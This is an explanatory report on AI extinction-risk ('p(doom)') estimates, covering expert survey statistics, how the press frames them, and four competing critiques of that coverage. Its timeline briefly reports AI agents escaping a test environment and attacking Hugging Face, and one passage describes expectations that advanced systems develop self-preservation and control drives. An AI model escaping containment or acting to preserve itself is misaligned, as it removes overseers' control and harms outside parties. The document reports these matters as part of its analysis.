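# Do the Media Overstate the Extremes of Expert Opinion on AI Extinction Risk?

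## What the extreme and middle estimates are, and what is in dispute

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers' survey answers range from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in December 2024. Much news coverage centres on people near the two ends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a dozen public estimates, including 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and below 0.01 percent from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The dispute is over whether journalists give such figures more room than researchers' opinions warrant, and whether readers end up thinking experts are more divided than they are.

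### How forum shorthand became an interview question

The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) means the probability of an event A. "P(doom)" seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning and AI risk. For years it was a half-joking shorthand that few people outside that forum and AI safety research knew. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4. By May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Eminent scientists were now telling reporters they were worried, and p(doom) was a quick way to ask how worried. The columnist Kevin Roose introduced the term to readers of The New York Times that December. Podcast hosts also began using it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave his estimate of 10 to 25 percent on *The Logan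 Bartlett Show*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces his answer.

Any estimate of extinction risk is a judgement, and there is no standard method for making one. As Grey and Segerie point out, there are no past cases to count, so each estimate depends on a person's beliefs about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how well institutions will respond. Hinton, who gives 10 to 20 percent himself, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026), an explainer for the news site Axios, quotes that remark directly after a series of such estimates.

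### What a given percentage refers to

The most commonly cited surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group asks researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome, called "extinction or severe disempowerment" for short, includes both futures in which everyone dies and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, with a severity comparable to extinction.

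Retellings of the survey figures easily leave out the outcomes other than extinction. The Hungarian business site Portfolio warned readers in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the figures are not the odds of extinction alone. But in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". That wording narrows the outcome to death and adds a condition that the survey question does not contain.

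Individual estimates vary in the same ways. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports the three personal estimates at the top of the table below. Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams works at OpenAI. The last row is from the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, as summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

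| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | within ten years |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | no period given |
| Williams (as reported) | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei | 10–25% | something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", misuse by people and states included | no period given |
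| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers | 60–80% | extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future | before 2050 |

Hubinger's "over 10 percent" expresses more alarm than a similar figure at the bottom of Amodei's range, because Hubinger means that everyone dies within a decade, while Amodei counts any civilisation-scale disaster and sets no deadline. The broader event must be at least as probable as the narrower one. The period can also vary within a single article. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has Hubinger's "next decade" in the body but "this decade" in the summary at the top, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

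The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, assuming business as usual, gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" there meant something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction. Scribner's explainer has a chart of those percentages shortly before its p(doom) figures, and a hurried reader could confuse the two.

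Speakers also rarely state what their estimates assume other people will do. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues for naming the exact class of events one has in mind, and mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. A commenter adds that the figure leaves out how people respond to the risk, and so makes doom sound like a constant of physics. A listener who hears only "5 percent" can't tell whether the speaker thinks the danger is slight, or thinks it is severe but expects governments to step in.

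### The two ends, the middle and the average

An estimate of 90 percent or higher counts as near-certain doom. An estimate of 1 percent or lower counts as near-zero dismissal, as does a flat statement that the risk is not real, since sceptics do not always give a number. LeCun, quoted by Scribner, called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and said any estimate would be a wild guess. Svenska Dagbladet also found a group of people who think nobody can estimate the risk. They fit neither category, and a list of percentages leaves them out.

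The upper band covers ten points of the scale and the lower band covers only one. Even so, at least a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1 percent or less, going by the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Near-zero estimates are therefore at the extreme of the scale but not rare among the researchers who replied.

Describing everyone in between takes a few statistical terms. Suppose that ten researchers give these answers, in percent (the numbers are invented):

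0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 90, 99

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5 percent, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 233, divided by ten, or 23.3 percent. Eight of the ten people gave answers below the mean. The two highest answers account for 189 of the 233 points. If those two people had answered 30 and 40 percent instead, the mean would fall to 11.4 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

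Outliers pull the mean above the median because the median is low. An estimate can be at most 5 points below a median of 5 percent but up to 95 points above it. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, the median p(doom) was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a reporter could truthfully present either as the typical view. A survey about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence shows the same effect with dates. Respondents chose the year by which they saw an even chance of its existing, from a menu that ran from 2012 to 5000. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) explains by noting that outliers could only be late.

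Quartiles are the answers that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter. In the invented set they are 1 and 20 percent (the middle answers of the lower five and of the upper five), so about half of the group lies between those values. They matter because a median by itself conceals the shape of opinion. Take a second invented group:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 95, 95, 99, 99, 99

The second group's median is 48 percent and its mean is 49, but no member's estimate is near either figure. The distribution is bimodal, meaning that it has two separate peaks with few or no people between them, as the quartiles of 1 and 99 percent show. A television debate between a near-certain pessimist and a dismissive optimist would represent the field fairly if AI researchers' estimates were distributed like this. It would leave out half of the researchers if their estimates looked like the first group's.

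The scale of a chart also affects how spread out the estimates look. Hanania observes that the answers in a 2022 survey were spread about evenly from 0.1 to 100 percent on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1 to 1 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. On an ordinary scale, most of those answers would cluster at the low end.

A "moderate" estimate is one near the middle of researchers' answers, which does not make the risk small. If a 5 percent estimate referred to extinction alone, the expected loss among roughly eight billion people would be 400 million lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses the analogy of Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It also suggests that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology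 without precedent. Readers could take the number either way. A complaint that the press neglects moderate views is not a complaint that it is too gloomy, because more coverage of the middle estimates would still leave readers with an alarming figure.

### Three separate questions

The charge that the media overstate the extremes runs together three questions, and an answer to one does little to settle the others.

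Surveys can show what share of researchers' answers fall in each range and whether the answers have one peak or two, but they cover only the people who replied. How well they represent expert opinion depends largely on whether those people resemble the ones who didn't reply, and on whether researchers who publish at conferences are the right experts to ask about extinction.

Testing whether coverage overstates the extremes requires sampling news stories, counting the estimates they quote, and comparing the results with a benchmark. The natural benchmark is the survey. If 30 of every 100 quoted figures were 90 percent or higher, and only 5 of every 100 researchers gave an answer that high, the press would be overrepresenting near-certain doom by a factor of six (again, these numbers are invented). The result depends on the unit of counting. If a story's headline gives 99.9 percent and its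 twelfth paragraph gives the median, a count of figures weights the two equally, even though the headline is more prominent. The comparison is also affected by every mismatch of outcome, period and condition in the table above.

Coverage alone doesn't determine what readers conclude about expert opinion. A reader could see figures in exactly the right proportions and still remember two warring camps, and another could read only interviews with pessimists and assume journalists chose them for drama. Only studies of audiences can show how often either happens. An impression of deep division doesn't have to come from the news either. Hanania concluded from the survey's quartiles alone that "the field can't agree on anything".

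### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that countries breaking limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres, an essay that International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* recalls.
- May 2023: Hinton left Google.
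- May 2023: Hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2023: AI Impacts put its questions to 2,778 researchers, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).
- December 2023: Roose's column brought p(doom) to readers of The New York Times.
- January 2024: The survey results appeared, from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.
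- December 2024: AI Impacts surveyed researchers again, its fourth round since 2016.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and Hubinger's public support for his warning, set off a wave of coverage.
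- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development.
- September 2026: AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 round.
- Autumn 2026: The nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, the subject of SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.
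- November 2026: Svenska Dagbladet's poll of Nordic researchers and experts found them split.

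## Four views on whether coverage misrepresents researchers

Some critics say reporters interview people who expect AI to save or destroy humanity and skip everyone else. Others say reporters frighten readers with extinction, which few researchers consider their main worry. A third group says reporters fail to take extinction seriously. A fourth view is that experts really are split and reporters are right to show it. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the critics are variously addressing how likely extinction is, which AI harms deserve coverage, and whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction at all.

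### Coverage offers salvation or annihilation and loses the middle

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes this case in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The trouble, she writes, starts with a "false dichotomy" in which AI either saves everyone or kills everyone. She doesn't claim that reporters ignore everything else. They cover it, but it gets less debate because it is less "sexy". In steps, the argument is:

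1. The public sees "two main visions of the future: utopian or dystopian".
2. In reality "there are endless options in between those two extremes".
3. Most researchers' views lie among those options in between. *(Most in need of evidence.)*
4. Editors favour the extremes, above all the frightening one, because "if it bleeds, it leads".
5. Coverage therefore gives readers a "shallow and misleading" picture of what researchers think.

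Weiss-Blatt comes close to the third step when she urges newsrooms to highlight "underrepresented, balanced voices", but she doesn't count researchers. Without that step, the argument shows only that coverage misdescribes the possible futures, not that it misrepresents the people who study them.

Her evidence bears mostly on the fourth step. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called a February 2023 story about a disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot one of the most-read in the history of The New York Times. Steve Rose of The Guardian reported that an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Ian Hogarth said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read piece on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. These anecdotes help explain why an editor would want a frightening story, but they are little evidence of how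 many readers moderate pieces attract, because Rose compared the two extremes and neither Scott nor Hogarth compared an extreme piece with a moderate one.

Weiss-Blatt's middle also differs from the middle of the survey answers. Her scale runs from paradise to apocalypse, while the p(doom) scale runs from 0 to 100 percent, and a person's position on one doesn't determine their position on the other. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That is well above the surveyed medians, but it leaves a 75 percent chance that things go better, so a reporter could accurately quote him as a pessimist or an optimist.

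Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes Weiss-Blatt as a critic of journalism that focuses on possible future extinction and so diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination, inequality and AI's environmental impact. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly objects that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

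The two would disagree about how to fill the gap. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, a Techdirt review of a 2026 documentary, Weiss-Blatt calls a warning about data centres and drinking water "highly misleading". But both would still object to the coverage if every newspaper stopped interviewing people who put the risk of extinction at 99.9 percent and interviewed people who put it at 5 percent instead.

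Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, divides the discourse more finely, placing talk about AI along three dimensions (valence, effectiveness and trajectory) and identifying four prevalent narratives: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, illustrates why two categories are too few. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes his reaction to Coxon's resignation post. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do any time soon, but also found the account "disconcerting (and plausible)". A producer who needs one alarmed guest and one dismissive guest would have to cut half of what Marcus said to use him as either.

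Weiss-Blatt also writes that dystopian depictions "have far outweighed the utopian ones". If she is right, coverage favors pessimistic views as well as neglecting moderate ones, and part of the remedy is fewer dystopian depictions. She also wants reporters to say who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Her main examples are the rationality movement, which grew up around LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and whose donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. Counting quoted estimates couldn't test this complaint, because coverage could quote a perfectly representative set of estimates and still leave out this background.

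### The division is real, so showing two camps is fair

Hanania thinks a non-expert can generally trust an expert consensus, but he found only disagreement in the survey figures. Severin Field looked for the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He started from the contrast between Yampolskiy and LeCun, surveyed 111 AI experts, and concluded that they split into two groups with distinct worldviews.

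People with the first worldview see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also tend to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. People with the second worldview see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they put more weight on safety research and caution.

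A defender of the two-guest format could argue as follows:

1. Where experts agree, reporters should report the agreement, and where they disagree, reporters should show the disagreement.
2. On extinction risk, in Hanania's words, "the field can't agree on anything".
3. The disagreement has two sides, since experts "cluster into two viewpoints". *(Most in need of evidence.)*
4. A story that sets someone who expects catastrophe against someone who dismisses it therefore shows the field as it is.

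Neither Field nor Hanania draws that conclusion about the press. The Columbia Journalism Review came closer in a June 2023 article about the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article argued that although experts might not agree that AI threatens human existence, their debate seemed enough to make AI "an existential question", and reporters might have to get used to covering it that way. This is a reason to cover the dispute, but it doesn't settle how many people reporters should include from each side.

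The third step depends on what Field means by a cluster. His respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and he looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together. For example, people who thought others overstated the catastrophic risks also tended to think that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Such a correlation doesn't establish that people gather at two ends with a gap between them. Height and weight are also correlated, but people's sizes vary continuously.

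None of the nine statements involves estimating p(doom), so the clusters can't show whether such estimates have one peak or two. More than three quarters of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a view that academics, industry staff and safety researchers shared. A debate between the two worldviews could easily hide this agreement.

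The second and third steps are also in some tension, because a field that can't agree on anything doesn't divide into two camps. In Hanania's figures, the middle half of the December 2024 answers falls between 1 and 25 percent. A spread that wide would better justify a panel of five than a debate between two people. One reader who commented on his post doubted that the spread mattered much in practice, since a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for "very similar policy responses".

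The defender can still reasonably reply that the worldviews matter more than the numbers. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10 percent because she thinks AI will most likely stay a tool but gives some credence to the agent picture. Readers need to hear both pictures to understand her moderate estimate. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, likewise traced the gap between doomsayers and sceptics to worldviews that technology shapes, in a CNN wire story carried by Scripps News in September 2026. On this reading, a reporter who interviews one strong advocate of each picture is explaining where the estimates come from. The fault would lie in letting readers assume that the two advocates' percentages are typical.

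Field's data leave it unclear how deep the split goes. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research, and he suggests that some are sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. If so, the division is shallower than it looks. But he also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and opinions hardly changed. Field took this as a sign that respondents' worldviews were robust. A short passage may be too weak to change anyone's mind, though, and his sample was small for detecting a modest effect.

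### Coverage overstates doom because most researchers worry about other harms

Ananya Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports what happened when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk did not make the ten most common answers, behind concerns such as malicious use, misinformation and jobs. Karanam calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk". Her argument becomes stronger with a further step from critics who doubt the predictions themselves:

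1. For several years headlines have been "full of" warnings about extinction.
2. Among the researchers the London team asked, "most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios".
3. Researchers who name another worry first think extinction too remote to deserve those headlines. *(Most in need of evidence.)*
4. The people who do predict extinction can't offer claims that anyone could test, so the strength of their case doesn't justify the extra attention.
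5. Coverage therefore overstates doom.

The London survey asked people to name their greatest worry, but that answer is weak evidence of what they think about other risks. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could honestly answer "misinformation", so the London result and the AI Impacts medians could both be accurate.

Karanam adds her own caveats. More respondents worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values than named existential risk, and the language of existential risk seemed to have "caught on". She also coded existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment separately, so counting them together would give a larger figure. Respondents who wrote "misuse" seldom specified what they meant, which may have ranged from petty fraud to engineered pandemics.

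Both surveys have drawn criticism. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the group's methods favourably with those of the London team, which had a much lower response rate and was less open about how it chose whom to ask. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

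The London team blames the imbalance on who gets heard. Tech Brew (2025) quotes its complaint that researchers' wide range of views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". In a later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write that a few such voices dominate public debate, which "tends to highlight extreme promises and threats". Like Weiss-Blatt, the team objects to exaggerated hope as well as exaggerated fear.

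The fourth step has advocates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". In the same wire story, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who holds a doctorate in microbiology, said that for an AI to wipe out humanity with a virus, someone would have to get the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, and then manufacture and spread the result. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already public, he said, but laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for legislation.

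*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who said that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because each contains critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his RAND colleagues had studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They granted that these threats "cannot be ruled out", but concluded that all three routes require human action and that anyone attempting them would face significant constraints.

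Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the details don't matter. He argues that a system able to improve itself would find methods that people can't foresee, so a failure to describe the method is no evidence of safety. The difficulty of one imagined attack doesn't show that every attack would fail. But, as Khlaaf objects, a claim that no method could ever be specified in advance is hard to test, and Soares explains why without making it easier to test.

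Karanam's argument and Khlaaf's also conflict. Karanam judges coverage by how well it reflects researchers' opinions, though she says those opinions are valuable for showing what worries people in the field, not for predicting the future. Someone who rejects the forecasts altogether would doubt that standard. If 99.9 percent is baseless because nobody can test it, so are 5 percent and 0.01 percent. Talking Points Memo applies the objection to everyone, describing current and former employees of AI companies as "putting probabilities on things" they have no framework for. This objection would stand even if news coverage matched the survey distribution exactly.

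Some critics accept that the risk has a small probability but object to how highly it is prioritized. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario that depends on dubious assumptions", though "not an impossibility". They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that academics can't study every risk. They add that an asteroid strike is also a real threat to the species, yet societies spend relatively little on preventing one because other problems are more pressing. Researchers call this the Distraction Argument, and *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* is an attempt to reconstruct it rigorously. Hanna and Bender also make the argument in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

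The Distraction Argument depends on the claim that attention to one harm reduces attention to others, which events in 2026 don't clearly support. Lennard observes that the executives' warnings came while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before talk of extinction became mainstream. Lennard finds the timing suspicious and thinks the talk of doom is a convenient way to avoid those harms. She may be right, but the opposition she describes was still growing when she wrote.

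The press critic Karl Bode (2026) is blunter about the cause, writing in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that "the tech industry convinced the press to hyperventilate over hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes how the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of existential risk in September 2023, praised American companies' "voluntary rules" moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's own AI law. Bode and AlgorithmWatch both accuse reporters and politicians of taking their story from the companies. People who think the press understates the risk make the same accusation.

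### Coverage understates the risk

On the day of the one-sentence extinction statement, CNN's media newsletter (2023) complained that news organisations had treated the warning as "just another headline" and that some major ones hadn't featured it on their homepages. It compared the mood to the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when newsrooms were following the virus without grasping how serious it was.

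One explanation is that AI companies set the agenda. Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford when he wrote his article, reviewed earlier research and concluded that AI coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes their claims at face value. Studies of British and Canadian news found reporters building stories around company products and announcements, with few critical voices. For that to support the charge of understatement, the argument has to continue:

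1. Industry sources lead AI coverage, and reporters often repeat their claims "at face value".
2. Industry sources play down the risk of extinction, or their product news crowds it out. *(Most in need of evidence.)*
3. Coverage therefore understates the risk.

Nielsen asserts only the first step. He criticizes coverage for inflating what AI can do, which could make the technology look wonderful or terrifying. He never argues that the press underplays extinction risk, and he acknowledges "plenty of sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots", citing Weiss-Blatt.

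The first half of the second step looks weak, at least for the best-known companies. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Axios lists Musk's estimate of the risk at up to 20 percent and Amodei's at 25, though LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it below 1 percent in 2023. A reporter who simply repeated the leading AI companies' chief executives would still often repeat warnings. That is why Bode and AlgorithmWatch can start from industry influence and reach the opposite conclusion.

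The crowding-out half is more promising. If most AI stories are about products and deals, a reader may seldom come across extinction risk at all, even if the few stories about it are frightening. Content analysis, which sorts a sample of news items by fixed rules and counts them, can test this directly. Nielsen points out that much of the research he reviewed predates the boom in generative AI, so his evidence can't settle the question for 2023 onwards.

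The other explanation is that reporters give sceptics too much room. Giving opposing views equal room when experts support them unequally is called false balance, and climate reporting is the usual example. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, which he says delayed policy, and writes that "AI safety skepticism could be catastrophic". He is discussing scepticism in general, not the press, and his next sentence warns that "undue alarmism" could also do harm.

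Shakeel Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, applies the comparison to journalism. After the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988, Hashim writes, reporters "peddled both-sidesism" for decades. He fears they are repeating the mistake with AGI, and that most of them respond to the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff". As an argument about extinction risk, it would run:

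1. For decades reporters treated climate denial as the equal of scientific consensus, and the public and policymakers took the problem less seriously as a result.
2. Informed opinion on catastrophic AI risk leans toward concern about as clearly as climate scientists' opinion leaned toward man-made warming. *(Most in need of evidence.)*
3. Reporters give flat denial of that risk equal standing with informed concern, or better.
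4. Coverage therefore makes the risk look more doubtful than informed people think it is.

Hashim's article, a prediction for 2025, is broader than this. He worries that newsrooms dismiss human-level AI as marketing, and he lists catastrophic risk among its consequences, alongside automation, warfare and the effects on democracy. He also wants reporters to examine how police and armies will use AI and how it will affect inequality, which Lennard would presumably welcome. He edits the publication Transformer and is grants director at Tarbell, which funds AI journalism, so he has a professional interest in seeing more of it. His description of journalists' reactions is also out of date. By September 2026 the Los Angeles Times was complaining that there was "scarcely a single news website or cable show" that hadn't taken up the doom story.

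Field provides the best support for the word "informed" in the second step, because his least concerned respondents were those who knew least about AI safety research. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read that research, so the concern may come before the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded his study. The correlation is compatible with Hashim's picture of well-informed concern meeting ill-informed denial, but doesn't establish it.

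Weiss-Blatt also alleges false balance, but she thinks the undeserved standing goes to people who proclaim the danger, whereas Hashim thinks it goes to those who dismiss it. Her Techdirt review objects that *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in March 2026, presents the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Yudkowsky as equal authorities. *The AI stories we tell* also uses the climate precedent, but to warn newsrooms against echoing industry optimism about AI's carbon emissions and water use.

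Whether a pairing of guests is false balance depends on the claim they dispute. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed give much more support to "the risk is serious enough to deserve attention" than to "extinction is nearly certain". Going by medians of 5 and 10 percent, a guest who calls the risk imaginary and one who calls extinction all but inevitable are both out of step with most of those researchers. A debate between the two would give each of them undeserved standing, so Hashim and Weiss-Blatt could both be right about the same programme. Climate is not a close parallel, because that dispute was over whether an established process was happening, whereas no one can yet observe whether AI will cause a catastrophe over the coming century.

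### Where the views conflict and where they fit together

Each view involves claims about what researchers think, what coverage does and what readers conclude. The views conflict most sharply over how expert estimates are distributed, because the defence of the two-guest format holds only if estimates cluster at both ends, while the complaint about a missing middle holds only if most of them fall in between.

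The charges of overstatement and understatement contradict each other only if they concern the same coverage and the same measure. CNN was describing May 2023 and the Los Angeles Times September 2026, and both may have been accurate at the time. The press could also publish few stories about extinction but fill them with people who are nearly certain of it. Extinction would then be rare in the news, but near-certain predictions of it would be overrepresented among the estimates readers see.

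The complaint about a missing middle is compatible with either charge. Weiss-Blatt pairs it with the charge of overstatement, and someone who objects to giving flat denial equal time could also want more moderate voices.

These critics make different assumptions about the impression the coverage leaves on readers, and none of them measures that impression.

| View | What researchers think | What coverage does | What readers conclude | Conflicts with |
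|---|---|---|---|---|
| The middle is missing (Weiss-Blatt) | Most hold views between the extremes | Gives the extremes most of the attention and neglects other AI harms | AI will either save or destroy everyone | The division is real |
| The division is real (built from Field and Hanania) | They form two camps with few people between | Shows both camps in roughly fair proportion | Experts are deeply divided, which is correct | The middle is missing; denial gets equal standing |
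| Doom is overstated (Karanam, Khlaaf) | Most worry more about other harms and think extinction remote | Gives extinction, and the people who predict it, too much room | More researchers expect doom than really do | Both forms of understatement, if they concern the same coverage |
| The risk is understated because industry leads (extends Nielsen, who doesn't claim it) | Many see a risk worth acting on | Follows company announcements and leaves little room for extinction | The risk is remote or not worth discussing | Doom is overstated, if it concerns the same coverage |
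| The risk is understated because denial gets equal standing (Hashim, with Field's climate comparison) | Informed opinion leans clearly toward concern | Treats flat denial as the equal of informed concern | Experts are evenly split on whether there is any risk | The division is real; doom is overstated, if it concerns the same coverage |

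## What surveys of AI researchers found

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers support the complaint that the media leave out the middle of expert opinion more than they support the defence of pairing two opposing guests. They also show that near-zero estimates of the risk are more common than near-certain ones, which neither side emphasises. At most about one respondent in twenty gave a near-certain estimate in 2023, while at least one in four gave a near-zero estimate in December 2024.

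### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what it asked them

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts identified about 21,800 people who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 no longer worked. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered 50 dollars, or the same amount to a charity, because a pilot had shown that payment increased the response rate. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 people took part, or 15 percent of those the emails reached.

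For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a rate of 10 percent. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. SMARTmania reports the same median and, rounded, the same mean. The answers were 21 months old when the group published them in September 2026, so they can't reflect reactions to the attack on Hugging Face or to Coxon's resignation. Portfolio also reports the survey team's caution that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. Many of the people whose estimates reporters quote work, or used to work, at those companies.

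Each respondent faced two questions about extinction-like outcomes. One told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist some day, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked directly for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, in one of three versions that AI Impacts assigned at random. The 2023 results were:

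| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances (the general question) | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, as one of five shares adding up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

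Only 655 people answered the third version of the question because AI Impacts did not ask it of everyone. AI Impacts reports that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and that at least 90 percent of the people who saw each standard question answered it.

The median was 5 percent in both question formats, but the means differed. The mean was 16.2 percent on the general question and 9 percent for the worst outcome when respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. The second format should have produced higher answers, because respondents were told to assume very advanced AI and because "extremely bad" is a looser description than extinction or permanent disempowerment. Its mean was probably lower because having to leave room for the good outcomes discourages very high answers to the bad one. The format therefore seems to matter mostly for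 the high answers, which include every near-certain estimate.

### A median that doubled while opinion barely moved

Between the two rounds, the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. A headline based on the median could truthfully say that researchers now think doom is twice as likely.

The gap comes from what statisticians call heaping. People asked for a probability usually answer 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent, and seldom give values in between, such as 7 or 12. The median therefore nearly always falls on one of the common answers, and it jumps to the next one when the middle respondent's answer does.

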